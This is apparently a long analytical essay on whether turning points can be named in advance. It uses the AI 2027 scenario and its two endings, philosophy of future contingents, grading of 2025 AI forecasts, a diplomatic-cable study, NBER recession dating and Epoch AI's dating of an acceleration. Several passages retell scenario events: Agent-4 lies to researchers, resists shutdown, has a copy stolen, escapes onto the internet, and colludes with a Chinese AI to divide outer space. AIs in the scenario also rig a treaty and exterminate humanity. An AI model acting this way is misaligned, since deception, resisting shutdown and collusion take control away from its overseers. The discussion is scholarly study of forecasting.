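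### Whether the ending gets back into the beginning

Kokotajlo and colleagues say that they started from the present, wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, and carried on until they reached an ending, without aiming for any particular one. They scrapped the draft and started again many times until they had a story they thought was plausible, which became the race ending. They added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome, and they looked for the most likely way that humans could stay in control from the same point in October. This time they did have an ending in mind, though only in general terms.

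In the interview, Kokotajlo adds that five people worked nearly full time for more than half a year. When they reached the stranger parts of 2027, they stopped to play war games and took ideas from them. The draft that became AI 2027 dates from December 2024. More than a hundred people commented on it, and the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author, rewrote it several times to make it more engaging. Kokotajlo says the content remained the team's best guess.

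Writers can know how a story ends without having aimed for that ending. The first time the authors wrote about 2026, they could have had only a rough idea of where the story was going. By the third or fourth attempt, they had already written several versions of what came next, which put them in much the same position as a historian. Gilman points out in *Thinking Historically about the Future* that no historian can write about Paris in 1789 without knowing that the Terror is coming, and that this knowledge determines which parts of 1789 the historian looks at.

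The finished text may contain traces of this. In the mid-2026 chapter, China's hackers think they can steal OpenBrain's model, but perhaps only once, and the country's leaders wonder whether to wait for a better one. The theft follows in February 2027. In August 2027, American officials plan for the government to take computers from other AI companies in an emergency and raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The government does this only in the slowdown ending, three months later, with the same figures.

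Neither example proves that the authors went back and added something to set up a later event. Governments do make plans before they act, and a forecaster who expects a theft should mention the preparations. The emergency plan may have been in the race draft already, and the authors may have reused it when they needed a way to strengthen OpenBrain. Nobody outside the team can tell without seeing the earlier drafts.

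A better example is the summary on the AI 2027 website. In the summary, researchers discover before the October decision that their AI has been lying to them about interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside an AI system. In the full story, the evidence is still circumstantial when the committee votes. The researchers establish the lie only *after* the committee votes to slow down, and this proof persuades the company to shut Agent-4 down. The summary may follow an older draft, or its writer may have made a mistake. Either way, placing the discovery before the story splits into two endings makes the committee that votes to race look more reckless.

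The method does give some protection against this. The players in the war games could not know the ending, because their own moves were still deciding it. Many of the early forecasts, such as a score of 65% for AI agents on a test of basic computer tasks in mid-2025, came from extending trends and would be the same in either ending. Having two endings also helps, because nobody can fit the early months perfectly to both extinction and a golden age. Knowing the endings seems most likely to have affected which events the authors included, especially those that lead to the committee meeting, because both endings depend on it.

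Rewriting also introduced ordinary hindsight. In an early draft, California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, became law, and the team changed this when it didn't. They also avoided forecasting the 2024 presidential election by publishing after it. Both decisions made the scenario more accurate, but as a result a few of its early assumptions are things the team already knew.

### The plots of the two endings

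The race ending looks like a tragedy in White's sense, with the vote as the fatal error. But White's tragedies leave survivors who learn from the fall, and in this ending almost nobody survives. Only readers can learn the lesson, and the authors hope they will.

Satire, in which apparent turns change little, fits the later chapters better. By 2029, politicians are celebrating a peace treaty that their AIs have rigged, and people who predicted a disaster have become a joke. Even the extinction comes with the grim aside that "arguably" only a few people died, since the robots keep scans of the victims' brains. If Agent-4 is the protagonist, the whole story is a romance, in which a brilliant researcher escapes from suspicious employers and fills the solar system with laboratories. White would say that the choice of a central subject largely determines the plot.

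The slowdown ending is closest to comedy, because rival powers make peace and a new age begins. The turning point of a comedy tends to be the settlement, which here would be the treaty of July 2028, but the scenario makes the vote the turning point. The treaty isn't much of a reconciliation, since China's AI betrays its own government, which falls two years later. An appendix also leaves open whether the Oversight Committee ever gives up its power. According to the appendix, the members probably settled the matter among themselves in 2028. If so, the narrator never mentions the event that decided who would rule the world, even though it happened during the story.

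The two endings share a passage almost word for word. In both, AIs in government manage the economic transition so skilfully that people are happy to lose their jobs, growth is "stratospheric", politicians become generous and new medicines arrive every week. This precedes an extermination in one ending and begins lasting prosperity in the other. The plots diverge because the AIs have different goals, which hardly anyone in the story can observe. Agent-5 wants to protect Agent-4, while its counterpart in the slowdown ending, Safer-4, does what its American masters want. So although the shared passage seems to support White by placing the same events in two opposite plots, the events are the same only on the surface.

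### What becomes decisive in later stories

At the start of 2026, a researcher working with the AI Futures Project published a scenario that changes two things in AI 2027. OpenBrain has two strong American rivals only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists being shut down by the company. The scenario keeps the original dates so that readers can see the effect of the two changes.

In this version, Agent-4 expects its developers to catch it. Because it handles much of OpenBrain's security, it can let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it in early October without anyone noticing. Later that month, the president orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. The shutdown is a large part of what saves humanity in AI 2027's slowdown ending, but it achieves much less here because the stolen copy has already allied with the leading Chinese AI. From China, Agent-4 spreads to other computers, and in November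 it releases itself on the internet and offers its services to governments that fear American domination.

The next crisis comes in December, when Iranian drones hit an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally had hoped for a war large enough to let them take over. They now think this is unlikely, so they offer a deal to the most capable American AI, which is loyal to its developers. The Chinese AI gets half of outer space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and humanity and the American AI get the rest. In White's terms this is a comedy, because the opposing forces settle, but humans lose three-quarters of outer space and most of them don't know it.

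So the decisive events in this story, an undetected theft and a decision not to escalate, are less dramatic than a vote on the fate of the world. The American restraint resembles the pardon of the soldiers who had defended the Bastille, which Sewell thinks may have mattered greatly because no slaughter followed. Comparing the two stories isn't a clean experiment, since the author also made AIs slightly easier to align and more persuasive, and made the American government more competent. But it does show that the shutdown matters less because the author changed an assumption about how Agent-4 would behave. A shutdown can't be decisive if a copy has already escaped. A dispute over which story has the turning point in the right place would be partly about AI systems and computer security, and evidence could bear on it.

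In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario subtitled "Plan A". The appendices to the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, had said that neither ending was a recommendation and that policy proposals would follow. The announcement of *AI 2040* describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction", and as plausible enough to aim for. In the story, the American and Chinese governments act decisively to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 until 2040.

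The paper states the turning point as a counterfactual, with a date for what would have happened otherwise. It is also meant to get readers to help bring the turning point about. This is close to Carr's account of planning. The plot is again nearest to comedy, because two rivals cooperate. White thought the ending of every history contains a moral judgement, usually unstated, whereas a recommendation states its judgement on the first page.

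A plan has to explain why anyone would carry it out. One reader who commented on the announcement praised the scenario's detail but thought it seemed to assume, without explanation, that by 2028 American leaders would see AI as a race to superintelligence with China. People in AI safety see it that way, the reader said, but most politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects. The reader also wondered why a government under such pressure wouldn't take over the AI companies. If the reader is right, the event that most needs explaining is the politicians' change of mind before the agreement.

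### Futures without a decisive moment

Other writers on AI doubt that there will be a decisive moment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between the invention of a method, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Adoption is slow because businesses have to reorganise and learn what is safe. When factories first replaced steam engines with electric motors, they gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned buildings and ways of working around electricity.

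If AI follows the same course, a historian could name many turning points in particular firms and trades, but perhaps none for the world as a whole. Schwartz would call this evolution. It fits none of White's four plots well, since nobody triumphs or falls and the changes are real. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with AI 2027 more over how fast AI can change the world outside the laboratory than over which kind of story they prefer. If AI can't transform an economy or an army within months, two votes on a committee can't decide the world's future.

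The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, offers five scenarios rather than one, including a rapid take-off, an arms race, a diplomatic settlement and a plateau in progress. Readers can ask which early signs would favour one future over another, instead of looking for a single turning point. But they learn less about how any one decision would produce its results, which is what Kokotajlo most wants a scenario to show.

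In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a possible catastrophe without a decisive moment. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AIs gradually take over these roles, the people in charge have less reason to care what everyone else wants. Each replacement may be sensible on its own, since the AI is cheaper or better at the job. The effects then reinforce one another, as when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence the laws. People could lose control for good even if no AI schemes or seizes power.

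Such a change would be lasting, and it might not have happened if people had acted differently, so it meets most of the definition of a turning point. But it lacks an event or short period when the direction changed. There might still be a last date on which people could have reversed it. The race ending of AI 2027 puts that date in December, when the mood is cheerful. But Kokotajlo and colleagues could name the month, even with a "probably", because they were writing the story.

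## Whether a turning point can be named before its outcome

Kokotajlo and colleagues published AI 2027 in April 2025 and set its decisive vote in October 2027. A historian who calls a vote decisive already knows what came of it, but they were writing about a vote that had not happened. Danto used the word "prophets" for people who describe the future as historians describe the past, which he thought was a mistake.

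### Prophecy and prediction

Röttgers's German introduction to the philosophy of history, *Einführung in die Geschichtsphilosophie* (2014), explains that Danto's prophet talks about the future in a way that suits only the past, or about the present as if he could already look back on it. Danto was thinking of philosophers who claim to know where history as a whole is going. He remarked that the one safe way to get a historical description of future events is to wait, see what happens and then write a history, but that such philosophers are impatient. Röttgers illustrates the risk with Hegel's idea that history is the progress of spirit towards freedom. Even if that were true of everything up to today, spirit might reverse course tomorrow, and later historians would describe it all as an excursion to freedom and back.

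Someone making an ordinary prediction says that something will happen, without claiming to know how later historians will see it. Astronomers, for example, can say when the moon will rise next week because they know the relevant laws. Röttgers adds the path of the Voyager 2 space probe, the return of Halley's comet and, with less precision, the yearly flu epidemic and election results projected from early counts.

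To separate the two, Danto imagined finding an accurate history of the 1945 battle of Iwo Jima, written in 1815. It records which private kills which sergeant, and with which of his five shots. A correct map of the night sky of 1960 among Newton's papers would be much less strange, because Newton had laws from which he could calculate it. It also isn't strange for someone to draw a treasure map and then bury the treasure where the map shows. The writer of 1815 had no law of battles and no way to make the battle happen, so nobody can explain how he knew.

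AI 2027 looks like the book of 1815, since it has dates, named systems and the number of votes on each side. But its writers say that it depicts "one of many possible futures". In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. A prophet in Danto's sense would have no median estimate, so his charge fits the way they tell the story better than what they claim to know. Their later scenario, AI 2040, is more like the treasure map, because they hope people will follow it.

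Danto also argued against foreknowledge in a way that is especially relevant to decisions. If we knew what future historians would say about us, we could do something else and make them wrong. Haddock thinks this doesn't work as it stands, because someone might know how future events are related without knowing anything about future historians. His version leaves the historians out. If I can easily make a belief about the future false, it could easily have been false, so it isn't knowledge even if it turns out to be true.

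Suppose a forecaster announces that a certain committee member will vote to keep using an AI system. The member reads this and intends to vote the other way, but she loses track of the discussion and raises her hand at the wrong moment. The forecast comes true, but the forecaster didn't know it would. In AI 2027 the vote is 6–4, so two members could falsify a forecast of the result by changing their votes. Nobody can falsify a forecast of the moonrise that way, so Haddock thinks the argument limits foreknowledge without ruling it out. He prefers to ask, case by case, what basis people have for claiming to know the future.

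### Tomorrow's sea battle

Someone who doesn't claim to know the future can still hope to be right about it. But if the future is really open, it is unclear whether a forecast can be right when the forecaster makes it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* traces the dispute to antiquity. A future contingent is a statement about something that may or may not happen, and the usual example is Aristotle's, that there will be a sea battle tomorrow. (Malpass, in *Between Ockhamism and the Thin Red Line*, doubts that Aristotle really makes the argument that philosophers credit him with.)

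In *Future Contingents and Relative Truth* (2003), the American philosopher John MacFarlane gives an example in which Jake says that there will be a sea battle tomorrow. There is a battle in some possible futures but not in others, and nothing yet favours either kind, so it seems wrong to call his statement true or false. The next day Sally, in the middle of a sea battle, tells Jake that he was right. Her reasoning looks faultless, because he said there would be a battle that day and there is one.

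Most theories reject one of these two judgements. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz gave statements like Jake's a third value, "indeterminate". But on his scheme "there will be a sea battle tomorrow or there won't" also comes out indeterminate, although it must be true. Richmond Thomason avoided this by calling a statement true only if it holds in every possible future, and false only if it fails in every one. The either-or statement is then true today and Jake's is neither true nor false, but Sally still seems to have made a mistake.

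Other philosophers side with Sally. On one view, a "thin red line" that nobody can see already marks one of the possible futures, and Jake's statement is true if that future contains a battle. MacFarlane replies that, if so, the other futures were never really possible. David Lewis rejected branching futures. In his view, each of us lives in a world with a single future, but we don't know which world it is.

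MacFarlane thinks we can keep both judgements if we let a statement's truth value depend on who assesses it and when. What Jake said is neither true nor false when assessed today. When assessed tomorrow, it is true from the deck and false from a future in which the fleets stayed in port. Besson and Hattiangadi (2019) argue that this view refutes itself, but someone who holds it could accept Danto's open future without thinking that forecasters talk nonsense. If a forecaster wrote in 2025 that a vote in 2027 would be the turning point, nobody could correctly call that true in 2025, but somebody in 2040 might correctly say that she had been right.

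A turning point is harder to assess than a sea battle, though, which Sally can confirm by looking around her. Someone who watched the vote would have to wait years to find out whether the new direction lasted, and she would never see what would have happened if the committee had voted the other way. MacFarlane's theory explains when a forecast becomes true, but it can't provide evidence about that alternative.

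### Three readings of one sentence

"The committee's vote decided the outcome" is a fair summary of AI 2027. That sentence can be read as a statement about the story, a forecast or a conditional claim.

The claim that the vote is a turning point is true of the story, because Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote one ending for each result. Readers can check this by reading both endings, much as they can check that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street. Danto's argument doesn't apply to this reading, because the writers decide what happens later and don't have to wait for it.

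Read as a forecast, the sentence means that in about October 2027 a real committee will vote on whether to keep using a suspect AI system, and that its decision will determine whether people stay in control. Danto's argument applies in full to this reading, because neither the vote nor its consequences have happened yet. But his argument is about knowledge, and a forecaster who gives the vote a 5% chance of being decisive doesn't claim to know that it will be.

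As a conditional claim, the sentence means that people would lose control if such a committee voted to keep using the system, and would keep control if it voted to stop. This could be right even if nobody ever sets up a committee. Some of the evidence is available before any vote. Researchers can test whether AI systems deceive their supervisors, and security experts can estimate how easily somebody could steal a copy of one.

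Danto's argument only partly affects the conditional claim. Under Thomason's test, the half about keeping the system is already true if people lose control in every possible future in which the committee keeps using it. If they lose control in only some of those futures, the result is still open even once we assume the vote, and a forecaster can only give it a probability. Experience helps less here than with Jake's statement, because nobody can test either half of the claim directly unless the committee votes, and a single vote tests only one half.

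Kokotajlo and colleagues say that their goal is predictive accuracy, so readers have reason to take the scenario as a forecast. That reading suits the early chapters, which are full of figures. It is more charitable to read the vote as a conditional claim about what would happen if such a committee existed, since Kokotajlo and colleagues don't claim that this particular committee is likely to exist.

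### A calculation with invented numbers

A forecaster who wants to give the vote a probability of being a turning point can multiply three chances, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

P(turning point) = P(event) × P(it lasts, given the event) × P(it would not have come anyway, given both)

Suppose the event is a vote, by the end of 2027, to stop using the company's most capable AI system, and the new direction is a slowdown in AI development that lasts at least five years. Ana and Ben are imaginary forecasters, and their numbers are invented.

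| Question | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Will the committee vote to stop? | 30% | 30% |
| If it does, will a slowdown last five years? | 50% | 50% |
| If both happen, is it true that the slowdown would not have come anyway? | 20% | 90% |
| Chance that the vote is a turning point | 3% | 13.5% |

Ana thinks regulators would soon have stopped the company themselves, while Ben thinks nobody else would have dared. The last question has to assume the other two, because a committee that votes to stop is probably under heavy public pressure, which also makes it more likely that somebody else would have acted.

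Now suppose the committee votes to stop and the slowdown lasts. Ana and Ben both gave this a 15% chance, so their forecasts get the same score. But Ana now thinks there is a 20% chance that the vote was a turning point, and Ben thinks there is a 90% chance. To choose between them, someone would have to look, as historians do, for other evidence, such as a draft order in the regulator's files or rival companies that slowed down without a vote.

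In the two endings Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote, people keep control if the committee stops using Agent-4 and lose it if the committee doesn't, which in effect puts 100% in the third row. They could easily have added a third ending, in which the committee keeps using Agent-4 and a frightened president shuts it down in December. That would have put the figure at zero. Their wish to show a more hopeful outcome was a good reason to write the slowdown ending, but it isn't evidence that a vote would make the difference.

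The reasoning inside the endings can support the third figure. The race ending explains why nobody steps in after October, and readers can judge whether the explanation is any good. War games might also help. If organisers ran twenty games in which the committee had to stop and twenty in which it had to continue, they could count how often people kept control in each set. The counts would still depend on what the players believed about AI, but no single writer would have chosen the result.

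### Grading the predictions for 2025

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of AI 2027's writers, compared the scenario's first year with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated how fast each quantitative measure had moved relative to the scenario, and put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they added that newer data suggested about 75%.

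Some of the results were clear. In the scenario, AI systems scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, by mid-2025, up from 72%. The best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. But its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than the leading company's did in the scenario.

Other results depended on choices the graders had to make afterwards. Seven of the fifteen quantitative predictions were about computing power, so the AI Futures Project averaged by category to keep these from dominating the result. A plain average would have given 75%, so the choice of average mattered about as much as the new data in July. The length of programming task that AI systems could complete grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace by one of the group's curves, but at only 0.66 times by the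 curve it had first published, which contained an error.

After AI 2027 came out, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with early-2025 AI tools than without them. The forecasters concluded that they had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research at the start, so they revised their starting point as well. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said this arguably made the grade too harsh, since AI did help more by the end of the year.

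Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, but not the size of OpenBrain's lead. The scenario had OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while they thought the real gap between the top American companies was two months at most. If rivals are that close, a vote at one company is less likely to decide the outcome, unless the committee can also restrain the others. So grading can provide indirect evidence about a turning point by testing the assumptions it depends on.

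Grading is less useful for predictions about AI systems' goals. One reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a system is aligned until something goes badly wrong. The two endings differ mainly in whether the AIs have the right goals, so their most important difference is also the hardest to grade.

By November, METR had investigated Anthropic, a leading AI company, and estimated that it was making progress about twice as fast as before, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that, if these figures are right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of AI 2027. In February the same group had found AI's contribution to research behind schedule.

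The evidence is disputed. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's conclusion but notes that the published report leaves out some of the findings behind it. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data on its own research work to find that the length of task its systems could reliably complete grew far more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 implies. Both findings can be true because they concern different companies and measures, but then "ahead of AI 2027" is true only for particular companies and measures.

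None of this tests whether the October vote is a turning point. When the date comes, anyone will be able to check whether a committee voted, but not whether its vote decided the outcome. The November forecast doesn't address that question either. In it, Lifland and colleagues expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and the committee votes on whether to slow down.

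Forecasters would also have to agree on what counts as the outcome. When Lifland wrote that humanity might no longer be in control within three to twelve months, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" complained that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, where these remarks appear, Zvi doubts that people will lose the ability to change course at a single moment, but he still finds it useful to talk about a "Point of No Return". That seems reasonable for planning, since a plan needs a deadline, but a forecast about such a point can't be scored until someone specifies how to tell that it has passed.

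### Change that fits no plot

Zoltán Boldizsár Simon, a theorist of history, doubts that stories can describe the most extreme technological changes. In "The Story of Humanity and the Challenge of Posthumanity" (2019), he argues that modern historical writing needs a central subject that persists through its changes, such as a nation or humanity. But some people expect technology to create beings more capable than humans, and such beings would replace that subject rather than continue its story. In his book *History in Times of Unprecedented Change* (2019), he contrasts this kind of change with the development historians usually describe, in which each stage grows out of earlier ones.

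AI 2027 gives him some support, since its race ending doesn't fit tragedy or romance well. But the path to that ending is ordinary. Companies buy more computers, systems improve, and officials come to rely on them. Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade the scenario only because its early stages continue trends that people already measure. A change might therefore be unprecedented in what it means for humanity and still develop step by step from things we can observe.

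Forecasters also don't need a plot with a hero and an ending. A conditional forecast needs a condition, a date and a checkable result. For example, if a company keeps using a system that has deceived its testers, what is the chance that its staff will be unable to shut the system down a year later? Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which people answered separate questions about the coming year, with no story connecting them. Respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

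Such forecasts have to use existing concepts, and Mink's point about missing concepts suggests that these may leave out what later turns out to matter most. Being able to shut a system down might later seem as irrelevant as the height of the fall from the castle window in Prague. But committee members have to vote with the concepts they have, and knowing whether the system can be shut down would help them.

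## Whether people recognise turning points as they happen

Recognising a turning point as it happens ought to be easier than predicting one, because the observer already knows what happened and only has to guess the consequences. Many people say they have done it, but their stories are poor evidence of how often such judgements are right, because people mostly repeat the judgements that proved right and often write them down years later.

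### Goethe at Valmy

The best-known example is Goethe's. On 20 September 1792, French artillery near the village of Valmy in Champagne stopped a Prussian army that was marching on Paris to rescue Louis XVI. Neither side pressed an attack, and only a few hundred men died, but the Prussians turned back ten days later. Goethe was there with the Duke of Weimar. According to his memoir *Campaign in France*, when his companions asked him that evening what he thought of the day, he told them that a new era in world history had begun there, and that they could say they had been present.

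Many historians now see Valmy in much the same way, since the French army survived to defend the republic that followed. The new National Convention abolished the monarchy the next day. But Goethe published the memoir in 1822, after he had seen the republic, Napoleon's empire and its fall, and nobody can check what he said that evening. A letter he wrote to his friend Knebel a week after the battle is better evidence. He wrote that he was glad to have seen everything with his own eyes, so that when people spoke of this important epoch he could say he had played a tiny part in it. So he did think at the time that he was living through something important, but he didn't tell Knebel that a new era had begun on 20 September.

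Even if Goethe did say it, one correct remark doesn't show that he was good at recognising turning points. To judge that, we would need a list, made at the time, of all the days he considered important, and a later verdict on each.

### Two million diplomatic cables

In *Predicting History*, Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) studied records that come close to such a list, a set of 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department and its embassies and consulates sent each other between 1973 and 1979. Most were about routine business, such as officials' travel plans. Decades later, the department's historians chose 1,723 of them, or 0.09%, for *Foreign Relations of the United States*, a published collection that by law must be a thorough and reliable account of American foreign policy.

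To measure how important each cable had seemed when it was written, the researchers used 22 labels that diplomats attached to cables. These showed, for instance, how secret a message was or how quickly it had to arrive. The label "Cherokee" meant that the president or the secretary of state should see the cable. Two historians who knew the period helped decide how many points each label should add or subtract.

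Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables were about the most important events of those years, including the Iranian Revolution and Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia. The score was much less useful over the whole collection. The official historians were only four percentage points more likely to choose a cable with the highest score than one with the lowest.

Risi and colleagues then built a rough version of Danto's Ideal Chronicler. They trained a machine learning model on the cables from 1973–1978, giving it the full text, all the labels and the historians' later choices. They tested it on the 321,654 cables from 1979, of which the historians had chosen 168. The first five rows below come from their results, and the last three are calculated from those.

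| Cables of 1979 | Score from diplomats' labels | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as important | 770 | 200 |
| Hits (historians also chose them) | 17 | 27 |
| False alarms | 753 | 173 |
| Chosen cables missed | 151 | 141 |
| Cables correctly left out | 320,733 | 321,313 |
| Precision | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| Recall | 10.1% | 16.1% |
| Gain over the base rate | 42 times | 258 times |

Precision is the share of flagged cables that the historians chose, which for the diplomats' labels is 17 ÷ 770. Recall is the share of chosen cables that the method flagged, which for the same labels is 17 ÷ 168. The base rate is 168 ÷ 321,654, or 0.052%, so someone who picked cables at random would be right about once in 1,900 tries. The gain is precision divided by the base rate.

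Both methods did far better than chance, but each missed more than four-fifths of the 168 cables that the historians chose. They had only three hits in common, so together they found 41.

The labels gave too much weight to secrecy. The score's worst false alarms were nearly all secret cables, often about sensitive contacts with foreign leaders. The model relied more on subject matter. It ranked a cable about Saddam Hussein's hold on power in the top 0.03%, although the cable had no urgency marking and went to many readers. But a cable about a State Department policy against hiring gay people got nearly the lowest score of any chosen cable. Diplomats had filed it as an administrative matter, and the published volumes for those years contained no other cable like it. Scholars now see it as part of an important moment in the history of gay rights. A gay diplomat in 1979 might have seen its importance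 immediately, so the filing system and the model may have missed something that some people at the time could recognise.

### How far the results support Danto

The results of Risi and colleagues support Danto, but less than their own comments suggest. They conclude that he was "substantively correct", and one of them, the historian Matthew Connelly, sees "a kind of narcissism of the present" in people's readiness to call things historic (*Automating History's First Draft*, Scientific American, 2019).

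Danto's argument was about knowledge, so he could have accepted that people sometimes guess well, even with a method that does 258 times better than chance. As Risi and colleagues say, their results do contradict the stronger view that nothing about historical significance is predictable.

Much of the poor precision comes from how few cables the historians chose. The diplomats' score wrongly flagged only about 0.23% of the cables that the historians left out. If the historians had left out only 168 cables, the same score and cut-off would have wrongly flagged fewer than one on average, and about 98% of the flagged cables would have been ones the historians chose. Recall would still have been 10%. The researchers found a similar decline when they mixed the chosen cables with larger and larger numbers of others, and they treat it as support for Danto. But a medical test for a rare disease also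 produces mostly false alarms, even though whether the patient has the disease today doesn't depend on later events. The low recall is better evidence for Danto, because rarity doesn't explain it.

The model isn't quite Danto's Chronicler either. It was trained on choices that historians made decades after 1978, and nobody in 1979 could have known what those historians would find interesting. The researchers also reported each method's results at the cut-off that worked best for the test year, which someone working in 1979 would have had to guess. But the model had only cables to work from, while the Chronicler knows what the Iranian crowds and the Soviet leaders are thinking. The model's failures therefore don't show how well a better-informed observer could have done.

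Also, some of the model's 173 false alarms may not be mistakes. The researchers found that 83 were about the same subjects as cables the historians chose. The historians may have left these out because they didn't need every cable about a negotiation, and they can't have read all two million. If those 83 count as hits, precision rises from 13.5% to 55%.

More importantly for turning points, a historian may choose a cable for reasons unrelated to a change of direction. A thorough record of foreign policy should include a well-written summary of a policy that stayed the same for twenty years, but it might leave out a short message that changed a minister's mind if a memorandum describes the decision better. The choice also isn't evidence of what would have happened otherwise. The sociologist Emily Erikson, who didn't work on the study, pointed out to Scientific American that it also depends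 on the judgement of a few historians. The diplomats' labels don't record whether anyone thought an event was historic either, since a cable about a hostage is urgent even if the crisis ends within days.

The study measures how well signs of urgency, and then the whole text of a cable, predict what official historians will find useful. This is some evidence of how well people can judge significance early, and it is much better than a collection of anecdotes. The model could also reduce how much a historian has to read. With a lower cut-off, it could discard 96% of the cables and keep 80% of those the historians chose, though only about one in a hundred of the remaining cables would be a chosen one.

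### How economists date recessions

Some economists deal with the problem by waiting. Since 1978, a committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, has decided when American recessions begin and end. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, a recession begins after a peak, the month in which measures such as income, employment and industrial production reach their highest level before a significant decline. It ends at a trough, after which activity rises for a sustained period. Both definitions refer to what happens later, as Abbott's do.

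The committee looks for a decline that is deep, spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. It has no formula for weighing these criteria, and an extreme result on one can make up for a weaker result on another. It waits to announce a date until there is no doubt that a peak or trough occurred. The table shows how many months this has taken.

| Peak | Months until announcement | Trough | Months until announcement |
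|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | 5 | July 1980 | 12 |
| July 1981 | 6 | November 1982 | 8 |
| July 1990 | 9 | March 1991 | 21 |
| March 2001 | 8 | November 2001 | 20 |
| December 2007 | 12 | June 2009 | 15 |
| February 2020 | 4 | April 2020 | 15 |

The National Bureau of Economic Research committee that dates US recessions announces economic peaks about seven months after they happen, on average, and troughs about fifteen months after. The recessions of 1990 and 2020 were already over when the committee announced that they had begun, and the 2001 recession was in its last month. In July 1981 the committee announced that a recovery had started a year earlier. It later decided that the recovery had peaked in the month of that announcement.

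Danto's reason explains part of the delay. Whether July 1980 was a trough depended on how strongly the economy recovered afterwards, because after a weak recovery the committee might have treated the downturns of 1980 and 1981 as one long recession. The delay is also partly due to the slow collection of facts about the past, since government agencies revise their figures and the committee waits for the revisions.

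The delay is also weak evidence of when other people noticed. In the last two weeks of March 2020, Americans claimed unemployment benefits in record numbers, so anyone who read the news could tell that the economy was collapsing. The fall was so deep and widespread that the committee was willing to call it a recession even if it proved short. A sudden, large change is easier to recognise early, at least when people already have a name for it and know what to measure.

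Because the committee waits, it has never changed a date it announced. But different measures of the economy can peak in different months. *The Business Cycle Dating Process* describes the peak of July 1990 as a "reasonable compromise", because employment had peaked in June and industrial production in September. The recession was real, but the exact month of the peak depended partly on which measures the committee thought mattered most.

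In August 2026, NBER's list still ended with the trough of April 2020. A peak may have occurred since then, because the committee has taken up to a year to announce one in the past. The list also doesn't show that any peak was a turning point in the full sense, because recessions end and the committee doesn't try to say whether they would have happened anyway.

### An acceleration dated to April 2024

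The best AI systems keep improving, so researchers who study AI progress have to identify when the rate of improvement changed rather than when performance peaked. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one score for each AI system, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses this index to date an acceleration to 8 April 2024.

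They started with 149 systems from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept only the 17 that set a new record. They then fitted two straight lines that met at a break, and tried 5,000 possible dates for the break. For each date, they chose the slopes that minimised the sum of the squared distances between the lines and the 17 records. The date with the smallest sum was 8 April 2024. The record rose by about 8.3 points a year before the break and about 15.5 afterwards.

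Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the researchers also used two statistical measures that penalise a model for extra flexibility. The model with the break still did better on both. When they drew new samples at random from the data, it did better in about 90% of samples on one measure and about 80% on the other.

Nobody could have found this break on the day. Claude 3 Opus then held the record with 126.6 points, and GPT-4 had scored 125.8 more than a year earlier, so a plot of the records would have looked almost flat. The record rose to 132.3 by late May and 142.3 by December, and the slope after the break depends entirely on these later scores and those from 2025. The method also ignores the first and last tenth of the period, so it could never have put a break at the latest date in the data. The index's scale was also set later, by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024,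 at 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

Even with twenty months of later data, the date was still very uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The two lines fit best with a break at 8 April, which does not correspond to any event in AI. The best date had been 9 April until a reader suggested a better way to join the lines.

Epoch AI later dated the faster pace from September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem in writing before they answer. That month is outside the interval given by the earlier method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures. Progress had sped up on three of them, where the best fit was one line for reasoning models and a separate one for the rest. But several smooth curves fit nearly as well, and a smooth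 curve may have no specific turning date. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had already warned that real accelerations might be more continuous than a single break.

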